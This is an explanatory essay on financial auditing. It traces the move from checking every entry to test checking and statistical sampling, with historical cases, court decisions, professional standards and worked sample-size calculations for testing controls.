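# From full examination to sampling and data analytics in financial auditing

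## What a financial audit promises, and how auditors stopped checking every entry

In a financial audit, an independent accountant from outside an organisation examines its accounts and gives a written opinion on them. The accounts summarise a year of business, chiefly in a balance sheet, which lists what the organisation owns and owes on one date, and a profit and loss account, which sets the year's income against its costs. A company's directors prepare these statements. Shareholders and lenders rely on them but can seldom inspect the underlying records, so the auditor does this on their behalf.

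Auditing is much older than the company. *Auditors*, an English textbook (Pixley, 1901), traces the office back to 1299, when the City of London had an auditor of its accounts. Auditors on medieval estates worked out what a harvest should have yielded and charged the local official with any shortage, according to *Auditing*, a historical survey by Maltby and Chandler. Parliament made audits compulsory for British joint-stock companies in 1844, made them voluntary in 1856 and made them compulsory again in 1900. Companies did not have to appoint a professionally qualified accountant as auditor until the Companies Act of 1947.

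Auditors promise less in their opinions than many readers suppose. In Britain and Ireland, the auditor judges whether the accounts give "a true and fair view" of the company's financial position. That judgement is not absolute, as the Irish law firm McGarr Solicitors explains, and an auditor, unlike an insurer, does not pay whenever something is wrong and a loss follows. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", which means a high degree of confidence, but not certainty, that the accounts contain no error large enough to matter. The auditor may knowingly leave small errors in the accounts, and may miss a large one despite careful work.

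### A small company's sales ledger

Suppose a firm selling catering equipment sends out 2,400 invoices in a year, totalling £1.2 million, and makes a profit of £60,000. Its sales ledger has an account for each customer, showing invoices, payments and the balance the customer still owes. On the last day of the year these balances add up to £150,000, which the firm records on its balance sheet as money owed to it.

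The 2,400 recorded sales are a population, the complete set of records about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion. The choice of population depends on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor who suspects that the firm invented sales should start with the ledger. Omitted sales won't be in the ledger, so to find them the auditor must start with the warehouse's despatch notes and look for each one in the ledger.

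If a clerk enters an invoice for £540 as £5,400, the £4,860 difference between the recorded and correct amounts is a misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change a reasonable reader's decision. This one is about 8 per cent of a £60,000 profit, which might or might not change a lender's decision. Auditors also have to add errors together, because a hundred overstatements of £400, none of them alarming alone, would total £40,000, two-thirds of the profit.

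A control is a safeguard that the company operates. In this firm, the sales manager must approve a customer's credit and sign the order before any goods leave the warehouse. In a test of controls, the auditor checks the orders for that signature. In a test of details, the auditor checks an individual recorded amount against evidence, for example by comparing the £540 in the ledger with the invoice, the customer's order and the signed delivery note. Success in one kind of test does not guarantee success in the other, because an unsigned order can still be recorded correctly and a signed one can be recorded wrongly.

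### The detailed audit

Victorian textbooks told auditors to check everything. The work had three main parts. Vouching meant comparing an entry with its voucher, the document that supported it. Checking the postings meant following the entry from the day book, where a clerk first wrote it down, to the right account in the ledger. Checking the castings meant adding up the columns again.

For the £540 sale, the auditor's clerk would look at the invoice and the delivery note, find the same £540 in the day book, follow it to the customer's account, re-add both pages and tick each figure. The trade called this "ticking and bashing". Vouching exposes an entry with no document behind it. Checking the postings exposes a sale charged to the wrong customer, and checking the castings exposes an inflated total above a column of correct items. None of these checks exposes a good forgery or a sale that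 nobody wrote down.

Pixley sorted the faults into errors of omission, commission and principle. These terms usually mean that a bookkeeper has left a transaction out, recorded it wrongly, or put it in the wrong kind of account, such as recording a repair as a new asset. He also had the auditor compare the company's cash book with the bank's pass book, which brought in evidence from outside the company. By the eleventh edition of *Auditors*, Pixley (1918) had added a chapter on the detail work, with an audit programme, a note-book and a method for checking entries. He meant the chapter for trainees, young practitioners and the managing clerks who supervised juniors.

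Pixley hardly changed his view of how much an auditor should examine. The first edition of his book, in 1881, called for an examination of all the company's transactions, and the tenth, in 1910, kept the same wording. The contents list of 1918 still states that an efficient audit "should embrace all the transactions". His view had official support. In 1849 a House of Lords committee on railway accounts had described the auditor's job as comparing the entries with the vouchers and investigating the authority for each payment. In 1885 a court declared that an auditor had to verify every item before passing it.

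In practice, auditors disagreed about how much to check. Lawrence Dicksee, whose 1892 textbook became the standard rival to Pixley's, met some who thought their duty ended with comparing the balance sheet with the books, and others who would trace every transaction back to its source. He thought most practical men held some opinion in between.

### When auditors began to test

Historians disagree about when auditors started to check only part of the books. Littleton concluded that auditors did very little testing, because he found so little about how to do it in the lectures that *The Accountant*, a professional journal, published in the 1880s. Lee saw little evidence of testing before 1900, while R. Gene Brown dated its arrival to the 1890s. Frank G. Short, an accountant with long experience in the United States, described a change there from detailed audits to test audits around 1900.

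Littleton's argument relies on the silence of Victorian auditors, who had reasons to keep quiet about any entries they skipped. Company failures in the 1880s and 1890s, including that of the Liberator building society, had brought audits before the courts and exposed the profession to public criticism. An accountant who said in a lecture that he skipped entries would have supplied evidence against himself.

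Matthews (2006) studied British audit techniques using a wider set of sources, adding interviews with chartered accountants and postal questionnaires to the trade journals and textbooks. He thinks earlier historians have underestimated how much testing the first professional audits involved, since nobody could have read all the books of a large company. But he also finds that the "bookkeeping audit", with its vouching, postings and castings, was typical in Britain until the 1960s, far later than Brown's scheme suggests.

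The two findings fit together once the clients are separated by size. A railway or a large bank kept its own books with its own staff, and its auditor had to select. A family firm often had no one capable of finishing the accounts. Its auditor wrote up the ledgers, struck the balance, drew up the balance sheet and then signed the result as audited. Someone who has just written up a set of books has been through most of the entries anyway, so full examination cost little extra. (It also meant that the auditor was checking his own work, which is hardly an independent examination.)

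Matthews's new evidence is strongest for the later period. Accountants interviewed in the 1990s could describe audits from their own careers, which reached back to the interwar years at best. For the 1880s, he relies on the same kind of printed record as Littleton but reads it more skeptically. I think the survival of the detailed audit into the 1960s is well supported, but early testing in large companies remains an inference, though a sound one, from the volume of their records.

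*From common sense to expertise* (Power, 1992), as summarized by Maltby and Chandler, argues that auditors were testing selectively about thirty years before textbooks such as those by Dicksee and the American Robert Montgomery discussed the practice. A "discourse of sampling" emerged only in the 1930s. Power holds that textbook writers then introduced scientific sampling to justify a practice that already saved money, and to give auditors the standing of a scientific profession. Selective testing had been treated as an experienced auditor's common sense, but it became a technique that could be taught and examined.

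If Power is right that textbooks lagged behind practice, a historian who dates testing by the textbooks, as Littleton did, will date it a generation too late. Power's claim that the writers wanted scientific prestige is harder to establish, because textbook writers commonly describe a practice after it has spread, even when they have no such motive.

### Why full examination gave way

Historians agree that the growing size of firms led auditors to stop checking every entry. Brown and Salquist (1972), in *Some historical auditing milestones*, trace both sampling and the review of controls to the growth of firms in the industrial revolution. Large firms borrowed from outsiders, who wanted an independent view of the firms' finances. No single manager could watch everything, so the firms set up internal controls. Eventually there were too many entries for anyone to check them all.

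At two minutes an entry, one clerk could vouch the catering firm's 2,400 sales in 80 hours. For a company with a thousand times as many sales, vouching the sales alone would take 80,000 hours, or about forty clerks working all year. The shareholders would in effect be paying for a second accounts department, and the opinion would arrive too late to be of much use to them.

Large companies also kept better books. Even in the 1840s and 1850s the bigger railways usually had an accountant's office with teams of bookkeepers, and by 1880 the Great Western employed a chief accountant. A staff of that size can divide duties. One clerk might open the post and list the cheques, a second enter them in the ledger, and a third compare the ledger with the bank's record. A mistake by any of them will then tend to show up in another's work, and a thief needs an accomplice. An auditor with grounds to think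 this arrangement worked all year can reasonably check fewer entries. Matthews likewise attributes the British changes of the 1960s to clients becoming larger and more professional.

In his earlier work, Brown wrote that auditors paid no attention to internal controls until 1905 and then gave them more weight in stages. The controls themselves are far older. Historians have found division of duties in medieval English estates and royal administration. In the twentieth century, auditors began to use internal controls as a reason to do less detailed checking.

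Brown tied this to a change of aim, from catching fraud to judging whether the accounts were fair. An auditor looking for theft may miss it by skipping a single entry, but one who wants to know only whether the sales total is about right can learn something useful from part of the ledger.

Later research has found no such orderly change. Maltby and Chandler cite work that describes the auditor's responsibility for fraud as a "continuing and fluctuating theme" through the nineteenth century. They add that some accountants of the period wanted to be the trusted advisers of directors. A leading article in *The Accountant* in 1883 described the true auditor as someone who discovered managerial errors and suggested remedies. An auditor with that ambition had little to gain from promising shareholders that he would catch dishonest managers. Shareholders continued to expect this, and the gap between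 what they expected and what auditors accepted has persisted through every change in technique.

### What the courts expected of an auditor

Two English Court of Appeal decisions, which Chandler (1996) compares in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, gave auditors their first clear guidance on the extent of their duty. In *London and General Bank* (1895), the court held the auditors liable for dividends that the bank had improperly paid, but it did not hold the auditors liable in *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a case with many similarities.

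The mill's manager had exaggerated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of each year from 1890 to 1893. The false figures made losses look like profits, and the company paid dividends out of those supposed profits. After the company failed, the official receiver sued the auditors. An early round of the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 1895. It was brought under a section of the winding-up statute that The Law Reports' *In re Kingston Cotton Mill Company* lists under misfeasance of officers. Mr Justice Vaughan Williams then ordered the auditors to repay the dividends, and they appealed.

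*The Duties of Auditors*, a comment in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald on a bill for government audits, quoted the appeal judgment at length that July. The auditors had taken the closing stock from a summary signed by the manager and had marked it in the balance sheet "as per manager's certificate". They checked that the summary agreed with the detailed stock accounts, but not whether those accounts were true.

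Comparing the stock journal with the company's other books would have exposed the manager. Those books recorded how much cotton the mill had bought and how much yarn it had sold, and spinning wasted 20 to 25 per cent of the cotton on average. For example, suppose a hypothetical mill starts the year with 100,000 pounds of stock, buys and spins 500,000 pounds of cotton, and sells 400,000 pounds of yarn. After waste of 100,000 to 125,000 pounds, it should have between 75,000 and 100,000 pounds left. If its stock journal showed 180,000 pounds, an auditor would need to ask why. Medieval estate auditors made much the same calculation when they worked out what a field should have yielded.

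The Court of Appeal accepted that such a comparison would have uncovered the fraud, but still found for the auditors. The manager had a high reputation, and nothing had made the auditors suspicious. The court held that it was "no part of an auditor's duty to take stock", and that they could rely on a skilled person for the figure. The judges restated the rule from *London and General Bank* that an auditor is not an insurer but owes reasonable care and skill. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and less care may be enough where nothing ought to arouse suspicion.

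Lord Justice Lopes said that the auditor is a watchdog, not a bloodhound, adapting a common expression of the day. Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*, calls this probably the best-known quotation in the auditing literature. In a longer passage, reprinted in Going Concern's *#TBT*, Lopes allows the auditor to believe "tried servants of the company", provided that he takes reasonable care. One London newspaper complained that the decision reduced auditors to counting machines, while the Hawke's Bay Herald thought it unreasonable to expect an accountant to value yarn.

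Both cases remained authorities, and the Supreme Court of Canada referred to them in 1940 in an appeal from Quebec that touched on auditors' breach of duty. The profession later raised the standard for auditing stock, in the United States after the McKesson and Robbins scandal of 1939. McGarr Solicitors note that modern professional guidelines generally require more of an auditor than *Kingston* did.

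*Kingston* was about accepting one figure on a manager's word, so the judges did not have to decide how many ledger entries an auditor must vouch. But their reasoning mattered for testing too. The court of 1885 had demanded a check of every item, and a duty of reasonable care does not require that. The appeal judges also gave weight to custom, observing that nobody had thought of putting the mill's books together in that way before suspicion arose. By that reasoning, a test became easier to defend as reasonable as more auditors took up testing.

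### Test checking around 1930

In 1929 a committee of the American accountants' professional institute revised the audit guidelines that the Federal Reserve Board had published in 1917, and made the evaluation of internal control an integral part of the audit. An auditor would assess the client's controls, then decide from experience how much detail to examine.

At the catering firm, such an auditor might think well of the bookkeeping and check March and September in full, 400 invoices out of 2,400. Suppose that three are overstated, by £120 in all. The auditor can't reliably multiply by six and put the year's error at £720, because March and September may be quiet months when the regular clerk was working, and the worst mistakes may be in December, when a temporary clerk was filling in. A dishonest clerk who knew the auditor's habits could also keep those two months clean.

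Even if the ledger was honest and its mistakes were evenly spread, the auditor could not tell how far the £720 estimate might be from the truth, or whether an error of £5,000 was still likely or almost impossible. If a colleague had checked 100 invoices, or 800, neither of them could have shown that the other had checked too few. To measure the risk, an auditor would have had to choose the invoices at random, and in 1930 auditors still chose them by judgement.

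## Choosing which records to examine

Auditors can examine a whole population of records, pick out particular items, or draw a sample meant to represent the rest. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), a study of seven large firms by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists these as the options under the auditing standards. One audit may use all three in different places.

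Examining every item suits a small population of large items. If the catering firm owns four delivery vans, the auditor can inspect all four. This removes sampling risk, the chance that a sample misleads because it differs from its population. It leaves nonsampling risk, the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a guide from an international accountancy body, gives the examples of using an unsuitable procedure and failing to recognise that a control has failed. A clerk checking 2,400 invoices may also check each one less carefully than a clerk checking 60. Software can now run a simple test consistently on every record, but a person must still examine most evidence outside the data.

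Picking specific items lets auditors use what they already know. Suppose the £150,000 owed to the catering firm is spread across 120 customer accounts, and the ten largest total £90,000. By checking those ten, the auditor covers 60 per cent of the money while examining only a twelfth of the accounts. The auditor might add an account with a round-number balance, or one that a departing clerk opened in the last week of the year.

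The other accounts still contain up to £60,000, as much as the firm's whole profit. Even if the auditor found no errors in the ten large accounts, he could not form an opinion on the others from that, because he chose those ten for being unlike the rest. The sales manager probably watches the big customers closely, and a clerk hiding a theft would do better to spread it over small accounts. Similarly, if three out of ten suspicious-looking accounts are wrong, that is no reason to think that 30 per cent of the ordinary ones are.

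To draw conclusions about the remaining items, the auditor has to sample them in a way that gives each one a chance of selection. All seven firms in the FRC's review let their staff test "key items" first and then sample the rest. The FRC's inspectors found that auditors rarely recorded why an item was key. When they did, they usually wrote that they had taken everything above half of performance materiality (a limit auditors set below materiality to allow for errors they miss), with little or no explanation of why they chose half.

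### Random, systematic, block and haphazard selection

For random selection, the auditor numbers the invoices from 1 to 2,400 and takes, say, 50 numbers from a random number table or generator. Each invoice then has the same 1 in 48 chance of selection.

Systematic selection is quicker to do on paper. The auditor divides 2,400 by 50 to get an interval of 48, picks a random starting point between 1 and 48, and takes every 48th invoice from there. If the starting point is 31, the sample consists of invoices 31, 79, 127 and so on. This works well unless the records follow a repeating pattern. If the firm sent 48 invoices a week for 50 weeks, always in the same order of customers, the auditor would draw the same customer 50 times.

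In block selection, the auditor selects a run of consecutive records. AccountingTools' *Audit sampling definition* gives the examples of invoices 1000 to 1049 and every invoice dated 15 April. Checking March and September in full is also block selection, with larger blocks. A short run of invoices is even less likely than those two months to be typical of the year.

Habit made block selection worse. In *Minimum Standards for Testing and Sampling Procedures*, Bowles (1951) described auditors who always tested April and August and almost never chose February, because they were still busy with the December balance sheet. Some left their coloured pencil ticks in the books year after year, so any interested clerk could work out what the next audit would cover. Bowles, a partner in the American accounting firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, also complained that when an auditor draws every tenth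 item, the other nine have no chance of selection. That is true if the auditor always starts at the same place, but a random start gives every item an equal chance.

Haphazard selection means choosing records without a structured technique while trying to avoid conscious bias. For example, the auditor leafs through the invoices and pulls out 50 from here and there. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular invoice had of being chosen, even though the sample looks random. Haphazard selection therefore cannot form part of statistical sampling, which combines random selection with evaluation by probability theory. Sampling is nonstatistical if the sample's size, selection or evaluation rests on judgement instead.

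### The evidence against haphazard selection

Auditors had long assumed that a careful person could choose records as if at random. Statisticians doubted this from the 1950s and 1960s on, and some experts recommended doubling the size of a haphazard sample to make up for any subconscious preferences. Thomas Hall and three colleagues tested whether larger samples helped in *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001). They asked 142 final-year accounting students to choose haphazardly from two simulated populations, inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced the students' choices, and asking for larger samples did not materially change the mix of items chosen.

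Examining more items does not correct a biased selection. Suppose that 4 per cent of the catering firm's 2,000 small invoices are wrong, and 1 per cent of its 400 large ones. The true error rate is 84 in 2,400, or 3.5 per cent. An auditor who tends to notice large invoices, and takes half the sample from them, will find about 2.5 per cent wrong on average, whether the sample has 60 invoices or 600. This habit would do no harm if small and large invoices had the same error rate, but the auditor doesn't know whether they do when choosing the sample.

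In *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (2001), Hall and his colleagues suggested that people may be unable to ignore an item's visible features, even though auditing guidelines require them to. They asked standard-setters to reconsider when to permit haphazard selection. However, their subjects were students handling physical objects, whereas auditors usually pick from a list.

In *Haphazard Sampling*, Hall, Higson, Pierce and colleagues (2013) summarised three later experiments, first published in 2012, that compared haphazard samples from accounting lists with random ones. The samples differed in several ways, as the researchers had predicted from people's habits of saving effort and deliberately spreading out their choices, and from differences in how entries look on the page. Random samples often contain neighbouring entries and clusters, which a person trying to look random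 avoids.

Haphazard selection is still useful when there is no list of items to number. An auditor at a stock count may walk the warehouse, pick goods off the shelves and check that each appears on the count sheets. For records that a client can export to a spreadsheet, the FRC thinks firms should encourage random selection wherever it is feasible. In several audit files, its inspectors found "Random" recorded in the sample-size calculator although the team had chosen items haphazardly. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to state a preference for random selection.

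### From munitions tests to ledgers

Accountants had encountered the idea of drawing entries at random by 1933, when Carman published an article on it, but they got a worked-out method only through research done during the Second World War. The US National Defense Research Committee developed a sampling technique for testing munitions, since firing every shell would leave none to deliver. After the war, Lawrence Vance, a professor at Berkeley, adapted the technique in his book *Scientific Method for Auditing*, and Bowles explained it to accountants in Los Angeles.

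The auditor first sets four numbers. In Bowles's example, an error rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable and one of 3 per cent is not. The auditor will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad set of records and a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good one. The formula then gives a minimum sample of 77. If all 77 items are correct, the auditor can stop and accept the records. When 3 per cent of entries are wrong, the chance of drawing 77 correct ones in a row is 0.97 to the power of 77, or about 9.6 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent limit.

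If errors turn up, the auditor may have to examine more items, which is why statisticians call the method sequential sampling. Under Bowles's table, with the acceptable error rate raised to 0.5 per cent, the auditor can accept the records after 89 items with no error, 160 with one, or 239 with two. The auditor rejects the records if the first 89 items contain three errors.

A colleague of Bowles could not believe that a sample of 77 items out of 100 million deserved as much trust as a sample of a million. Bowles asked whether he had ever tested the sea with his toe, and what percentage of the Pacific Ocean he thought he had sampled. The arithmetic supports Bowles better than this analogy does, because the sea is well mixed and a ledger isn't. A few entries can represent a whole ledger only if they are chosen at random. Bowles accepted that a larger sample gives more assurance, other things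 being equal, but he argued that a million items chosen by a pattern known to the clerks could give less assurance than 77 chosen at random.

The method counted errors but ignored their size, so a one-cent mistake counted as much as a $100,000 one. This was a serious gap for auditors but not for munitions inspectors, since a shell either works or doesn't. Bowles suggested sorting the records into groups by amount and testing each group separately.

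By 1955 a small group of accountants and statisticians, some from universities and some from practice, was working together in Pittsburgh. Trueblood and Cooper (1955), in *Research and Practice in Statistical Applications to Accounting, Auditing, and Management Control*, reported that the group was making faster progress with accounting procedures and management controls than with purely audit problems. One likely reason is that a company can check a sample's result against a complete count, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

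### Counting a factory's stock with sealed envelopes

In 1953 the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company took a random sample of about 500 of the 5,000 items in one assembly department. The resulting estimate of the department's stock came within 0.1 per cent of the full count. Sayad (1958) described the test to internal auditors in Saint Louis in *Statistical Sampling Techniques and Their Application to Inventories*. He was a partner in Haskins & Sells, an accounting firm whose representatives had helped to develop the sampling plan.

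The company then planned to sample all its half-finished goods, with advice from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. About 6 per cent of the lots were worth more than $500 each, and they made up 54.6 per cent of the value. The company decided to count all of these and sample a tenth of the rest. Government rules also required it to count certain military goods in full. In 1955 it tried the plan alongside a complete count, and the two values differed by 0.8 per cent.

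In 1956 the company relied on the sample alone. Counters put slips numbered 1 to 20 on each group of twenty low-value lots, and only then opened a sealed envelope containing two numbers that statisticians had taken from tables of random numbers. They counted the two lots with those numbers and multiplied their value by ten to estimate the value of the group. Counters could not avoid an awkward bin, because nobody on the floor knew which lots would be chosen until the slips were in place.

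The factory finished its count in 16 hours, compared with five days for earlier counts. At first, sampling reduced costs less than it reduced working hours. In a trial in two departments, hours fell from 1,347 to 719, but the cost fell only from $2,670 to $2,275. The chief accountant also claimed that sampling was more accurate than a complete count. This is possible, since people who count only a tenth of the low-value lots may take more care than people who count them all. But the company had measured the sample's accuracy against the complete count, so its figures can't show which was more accurate.

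Honeywell also labelled one lot in each pair Y and the other Z. It made one estimate from all the Y lots and another from all the Z lots, and treated the difference between them as the maximum error. The actual error could have been larger, because two estimates can agree by chance when both are wrong. A large difference would still have been a useful warning, and auditors who chose their samples by judgement had no similar check.

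### How the American Institute came to permit statistical sampling

The American accountants' professional body, which became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in 1957, took up the question in the same decade. *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession to investigate the use* (Tucker and Lordi, 1997) reports that accountants were growing dissatisfied with the traditional tests and could see statistical sampling working in industry. Large corporations had begun to use it in their own accounting. Some accountants also doubted that a traditional test would hold up in court if a statistician challenged it.

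The Institute collected case studies and legal opinions, reviewed the mathematics and began a collaboration with the American Statistical Association. The national accounting firms told one another about their experiments. Tucker and Lordi give much of the credit to three men, without whom they believe the adoption of sampling would have taken significantly longer: Robert Trueblood, of the Pittsburgh group; Oscar Gellein, who spoke on the subject at the Institute's annual meeting in 1959; and Kenneth Stringer of Haskins & Sells. Gellein was a mentor to Stringer, whose sampling plan the firm adopted in 1962 (Tucker 1994). But Tucker and Lordi also describe pressure from clients, courts and statisticians, which suggests that the profession would have had to deal with the question anyway.

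The Institute approved statistical sampling in cautious steps. Stringer (1972) gives an insider's account of them in *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*. In February 1962 the Institute's committee on statistical sampling declared that auditing standards permitted the technique. In December 1963 the more senior committee on auditing procedure wrote that auditors "might consider using" it, which Stringer took as a sign that this committee was less enthusiastic and less knowledgeable. A July 1964 report described its use as "permissive rather than mandatory". In 1966 the Institute issued guidance for auditors whose clients sampled their inventories instead of counting everything. Honeywell had sampled its inventories ten years earlier.

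Even in 1972, some members of the auditing committee worried that a long discussion of statistical sampling would give too much prominence to a technique that was merely permitted. The drafters therefore moved the discussion to appendices.

The Institute issued a standard on audit sampling, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39), in 1981. It allowed both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and with either method auditors had to select a sample they could expect to be representative. The AICPA's *Proposed statement on auditing standards* (1980) had explained that auditors often know which accounts are more likely to contain errors and can concentrate on those. The Institute expected the new guidance to help most with balances about which auditors had no special knowledge.

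Auditors could thus still choose either approach. Later American standards narrowed the difference by requiring nonstatistical samples to be comparable in size to well-designed statistical ones. An auditor can meet that requirement and still choose the items haphazardly.

### Judgement, training and the courtroom

Bowles argued for statistical sampling partly on legal grounds. If an auditor had to justify a test, a scientific design would limit the argument to the choice of method and the interpretation of the results. Without such a design, the amount of checking could depend on the fee, illness or the auditor's mood. Two auditors who set the same risks and error rates will arrive at the same sample size, whatever the budget. Akresh and Zuber (1981), in *Exploring Statistical Sampling*, likewise called the resulting information defensible and objective, and argued that the method could reduce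 audit costs.

Many auditors thought that formulas would replace their judgement. Sayad, who favoured statistical sampling for some tasks, insisted that it could not replace judgement about which areas to test and how far. An auditor bases an opinion on many connected tests and on knowledge of the business, so no single sample can supply it. The Institute's committee answered in 1962 that statistical techniques measure precision (how close an estimate is likely to be) and reliability (how confident one may be in it), but that the auditor still has to use judgement to decide how much of each is enough.

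Stringer added that it is more rational to measure the parts of a problem that can be measured than to leave everything to impression. His argument is strong for sample size and selection. An experienced auditor may know that December is a risky month and can test it separately, but experience gives no comparable advantage in choosing among 2,000 ordinary invoices.

Training was a more practical obstacle. Stringer blamed the slow progress partly on auditors' unfamiliarity with statistics and partly on the difficulty of stating audit aims in measurable terms. Sudibyo (2000), in *The Adequacy of CPAs' Understanding of the Relative Seriousness*, used a 1984 postal survey of the Institute's members to examine whether they understood how serious the risk of rejecting a sound balance is relative to the risk of accepting a wrong one in statistical sampling. He concluded that they generally did not.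 Nearly forty years after that survey, the FRC found that some firms struggled at first to explain how their methods had developed from the underlying statistics.

Random selection is the easy part of statistical sampling, since a spreadsheet can do it in a moment. The hard parts are setting acceptable levels of risk beforehand and interpreting the errors afterwards. The cost of training therefore no longer justifies choosing haphazardly from an electronic list.

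Practitioners have disagreed about whether statistical or nonstatistical sampling better protects an auditor from liability. *Statistical or Non-Statistical Sampling*, a comparison of the two, reports that some consider a statistical sample easier to defend, while others find a nonstatistical one easier to justify. Both views make sense. A statistician called as a witness could easily attack a haphazard sample. But an auditor who plans for a 5 per cent risk has recorded in advance a one in twenty chance of accepting a materially wrong balance, and a shareholder's lawyer may cite that figure in court. An auditor who selects by judgement also runs a risk, perhaps a larger one, but leaves no figure in the file. The legal opinions that the Institute obtained helped statistical sampling win acceptance, as Tucker and Lordi found, but evidently did not reassure everyone.

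### Which approach firms have used

Audit firms have shifted between statistical and nonstatistical sampling since 1980. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, cite a 1980 survey by Abraham Akresh as evidence that almost all firms then used statistical approaches. Akresh advocated statistical sampling and sat on the subcommittee that wrote *Audit Sampling* (1983), the AICPA's guide to the new standard. John Sullivan reported in 1992 that almost all firms were using nonstatistical approaches. A survey of working auditors published in 2002 also found that most samples were nonstatistical and that haphazard selection was the usual method.

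Nobody has firmly established why the large firms turned away from statistical sampling in the 1980s. SAS 39 had explicitly allowed them to use judgement, which was cheaper to teach. Sullivan's report appeared in a paper about litigation risk, so the fear of lawsuits may have contributed. How structured a firm's audit methods were may also have mattered. Kinney (1986) found in *Audit Technology and Preferences for Auditing Standards* that firms with highly structured methods tended to support the standards proposed in the early 1980s, while less structured firms did not, and that firm size made no difference. A firm that already followed set procedures would probably be more comfortable with a formula for sample size.

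Christensen and colleagues put open-ended questions to the sampling experts at the national offices of six firms, the Big Four and two other international ones. For tests of controls, three firms used statistical methods and three used nonstatistical ones. For tests of details, the split was four to two. The researchers didn't ask why each firm chose its method. The firms also set different inputs, which could lead to quite different sample sizes.

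Five of the six firms still allowed haphazard selection for tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. All six used it to some extent in tests of details. Three of them required a larger sample for those tests, though that remedy had failed in the student experiment.

These labels can make the firms look further apart than they are. Christensen and colleagues count a sample as nonstatistical if any of its three stages (size, selection and evaluation) departs from statistical theory. A firm that calculates the size by formula but picks the items haphazardly is therefore grouped with one that relies on judgement throughout. The firms' answers also describe head-office policy, which teams in the field might not follow.

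The FRC's 2023 review covered seven firms, and its inspectors also looked at sampling in eight audits in progress. Five firms had no preferred method for tests of details and left the choice to the audit team. One preferred monetary unit sampling, in which each pound, rather than each record, has an equal chance of selection, because it was easier to apply consistently. Another preferred nonstatistical sampling but said its results were broadly in line with statistical principles. When the FRC ran the same high-risk case through all seven firms' calculators, the sample sizes ranged only from 71 to 79. Most of the firms had based their methods on the AICPA's sampling guide, whose latest edition, *Audit Sampling* (2025), still presents both statistical and nonstatistical sampling.

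## Sampling to test whether controls worked

Like Bowles's method, a test of controls can count errors without measuring their size, because a manager either approved an order or didn't. The result helps the catering firm's auditor decide how many invoices to check in detail.

Auditors still commonly sample controls despite newer data tools, the FRC found. According to Christensen and colleagues, large firms often use sampling for manual controls that an auditor can inspect or repeat, and less often for automated ones. A program that blocks unapproved orders should work the same way every time until somebody changes it, whereas a busy manager may forget to check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of American listed companies, says in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence.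 For these, the auditor has to watch the staff at work or question them.

### Testing the sales manager's signature

The auditor first decides what counts as a deviation. At the catering firm, it could be an order despatched without a sales manager's signature dated that day or earlier. "Weak credit control" would be too vague, because two auditors could disagree about the same order. The auditor should also decide beforehand how to treat unclear cases, such as an order signed by a deputy while the manager is on holiday. If the firm needs both a credit check and a signature to prevent bad sales, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat the two as a single procedure, so an order that lacks either one is a deviation.

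The population is all 2,400 orders the firm despatched during the year. The auditor should select the sample from the warehouse's despatch notes, because an order that bypassed the manager may be missing from the file of approved orders. An auditor who tests in October can draw conclusions only about orders despatched by then, and needs further evidence for the rest of the year.

Next, the auditor sets the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which he would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5 per cent or less for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10 per cent or more for one who plans to rely on it less or has other evidence. It also mentions a 5 to 10 per cent risk of trusting a control too much, equivalent to a confidence level of 90 to 95 per cent.

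A deviation is not necessarily a misstatement, so a tolerable rate of 5 per cent is less generous than it may sound. If the manager forgot to sign 5 per cent of the orders, and one in ten of those orders led to a wrong entry in the ledger, only 0.5 per cent of all orders would be both unsigned and wrongly recorded.

The auditor then draws orders at random and inspects each one. The PCAOB and the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, tell auditors to count an item they can't test, such as a missing order, as a deviation rather than replace it, since otherwise a company could improve its test results by losing documents. Auditors can replace an item if the test doesn't apply to it, for example because the customer paid in advance and needed no credit.

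A manager's signature on an order doesn't show that he looked at the customer's credit first. He may have signed fifty orders at once without reading them. This is a nonsampling risk, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The auditor could repeat the credit check on some of the orders to see whether the manager should have approved them.

### How many orders to inspect

Suppose a proportion p of the orders are unsigned. The chance that a randomly chosen order is signed is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all signed is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who will accept the control only if the sample is clean sets p at the tolerable rate and looks for the smallest n that satisfies

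(1 − p)^n ≤ accepted risk.

At 90 per cent confidence, the accepted risk is 10 per cent. If the tolerable rate is also 10 per cent, the chance of a clean sample with 21 orders is 0.9^21, or 10.9 per cent, which is slightly too high. With 22 it is 9.8 per cent, so the auditor needs 22 orders. For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, 58 orders give 5.1 per cent and 59 give 4.8 per cent, so the auditor needs 59.

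| Tolerable rate | Sample at 90% confidence | Sample at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 8% | 28 | 36 |
| 6% | 38 | 49 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

When the tolerable rate is small, the sample size is roughly 2.3 divided by that rate at 90 per cent confidence, and 3 divided by it at 95 per cent. Halving the tolerable rate therefore about doubles the sample size.

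Christensen and colleagues calculated the same range of 22 to 59 items from the settings that large firms reported. The firms typically planned for no deviations, with tolerable rates between 5 and 10 per cent. One firm allowed a confidence level as low as 60 per cent, which the researchers thought it might use where the auditor gives no separate opinion on the company's controls. At 60 per cent confidence and a tolerable rate of 10 per cent, the formula requires only nine items, so the range of 22 to 59 doesn't cover every sample size the firms allowed.

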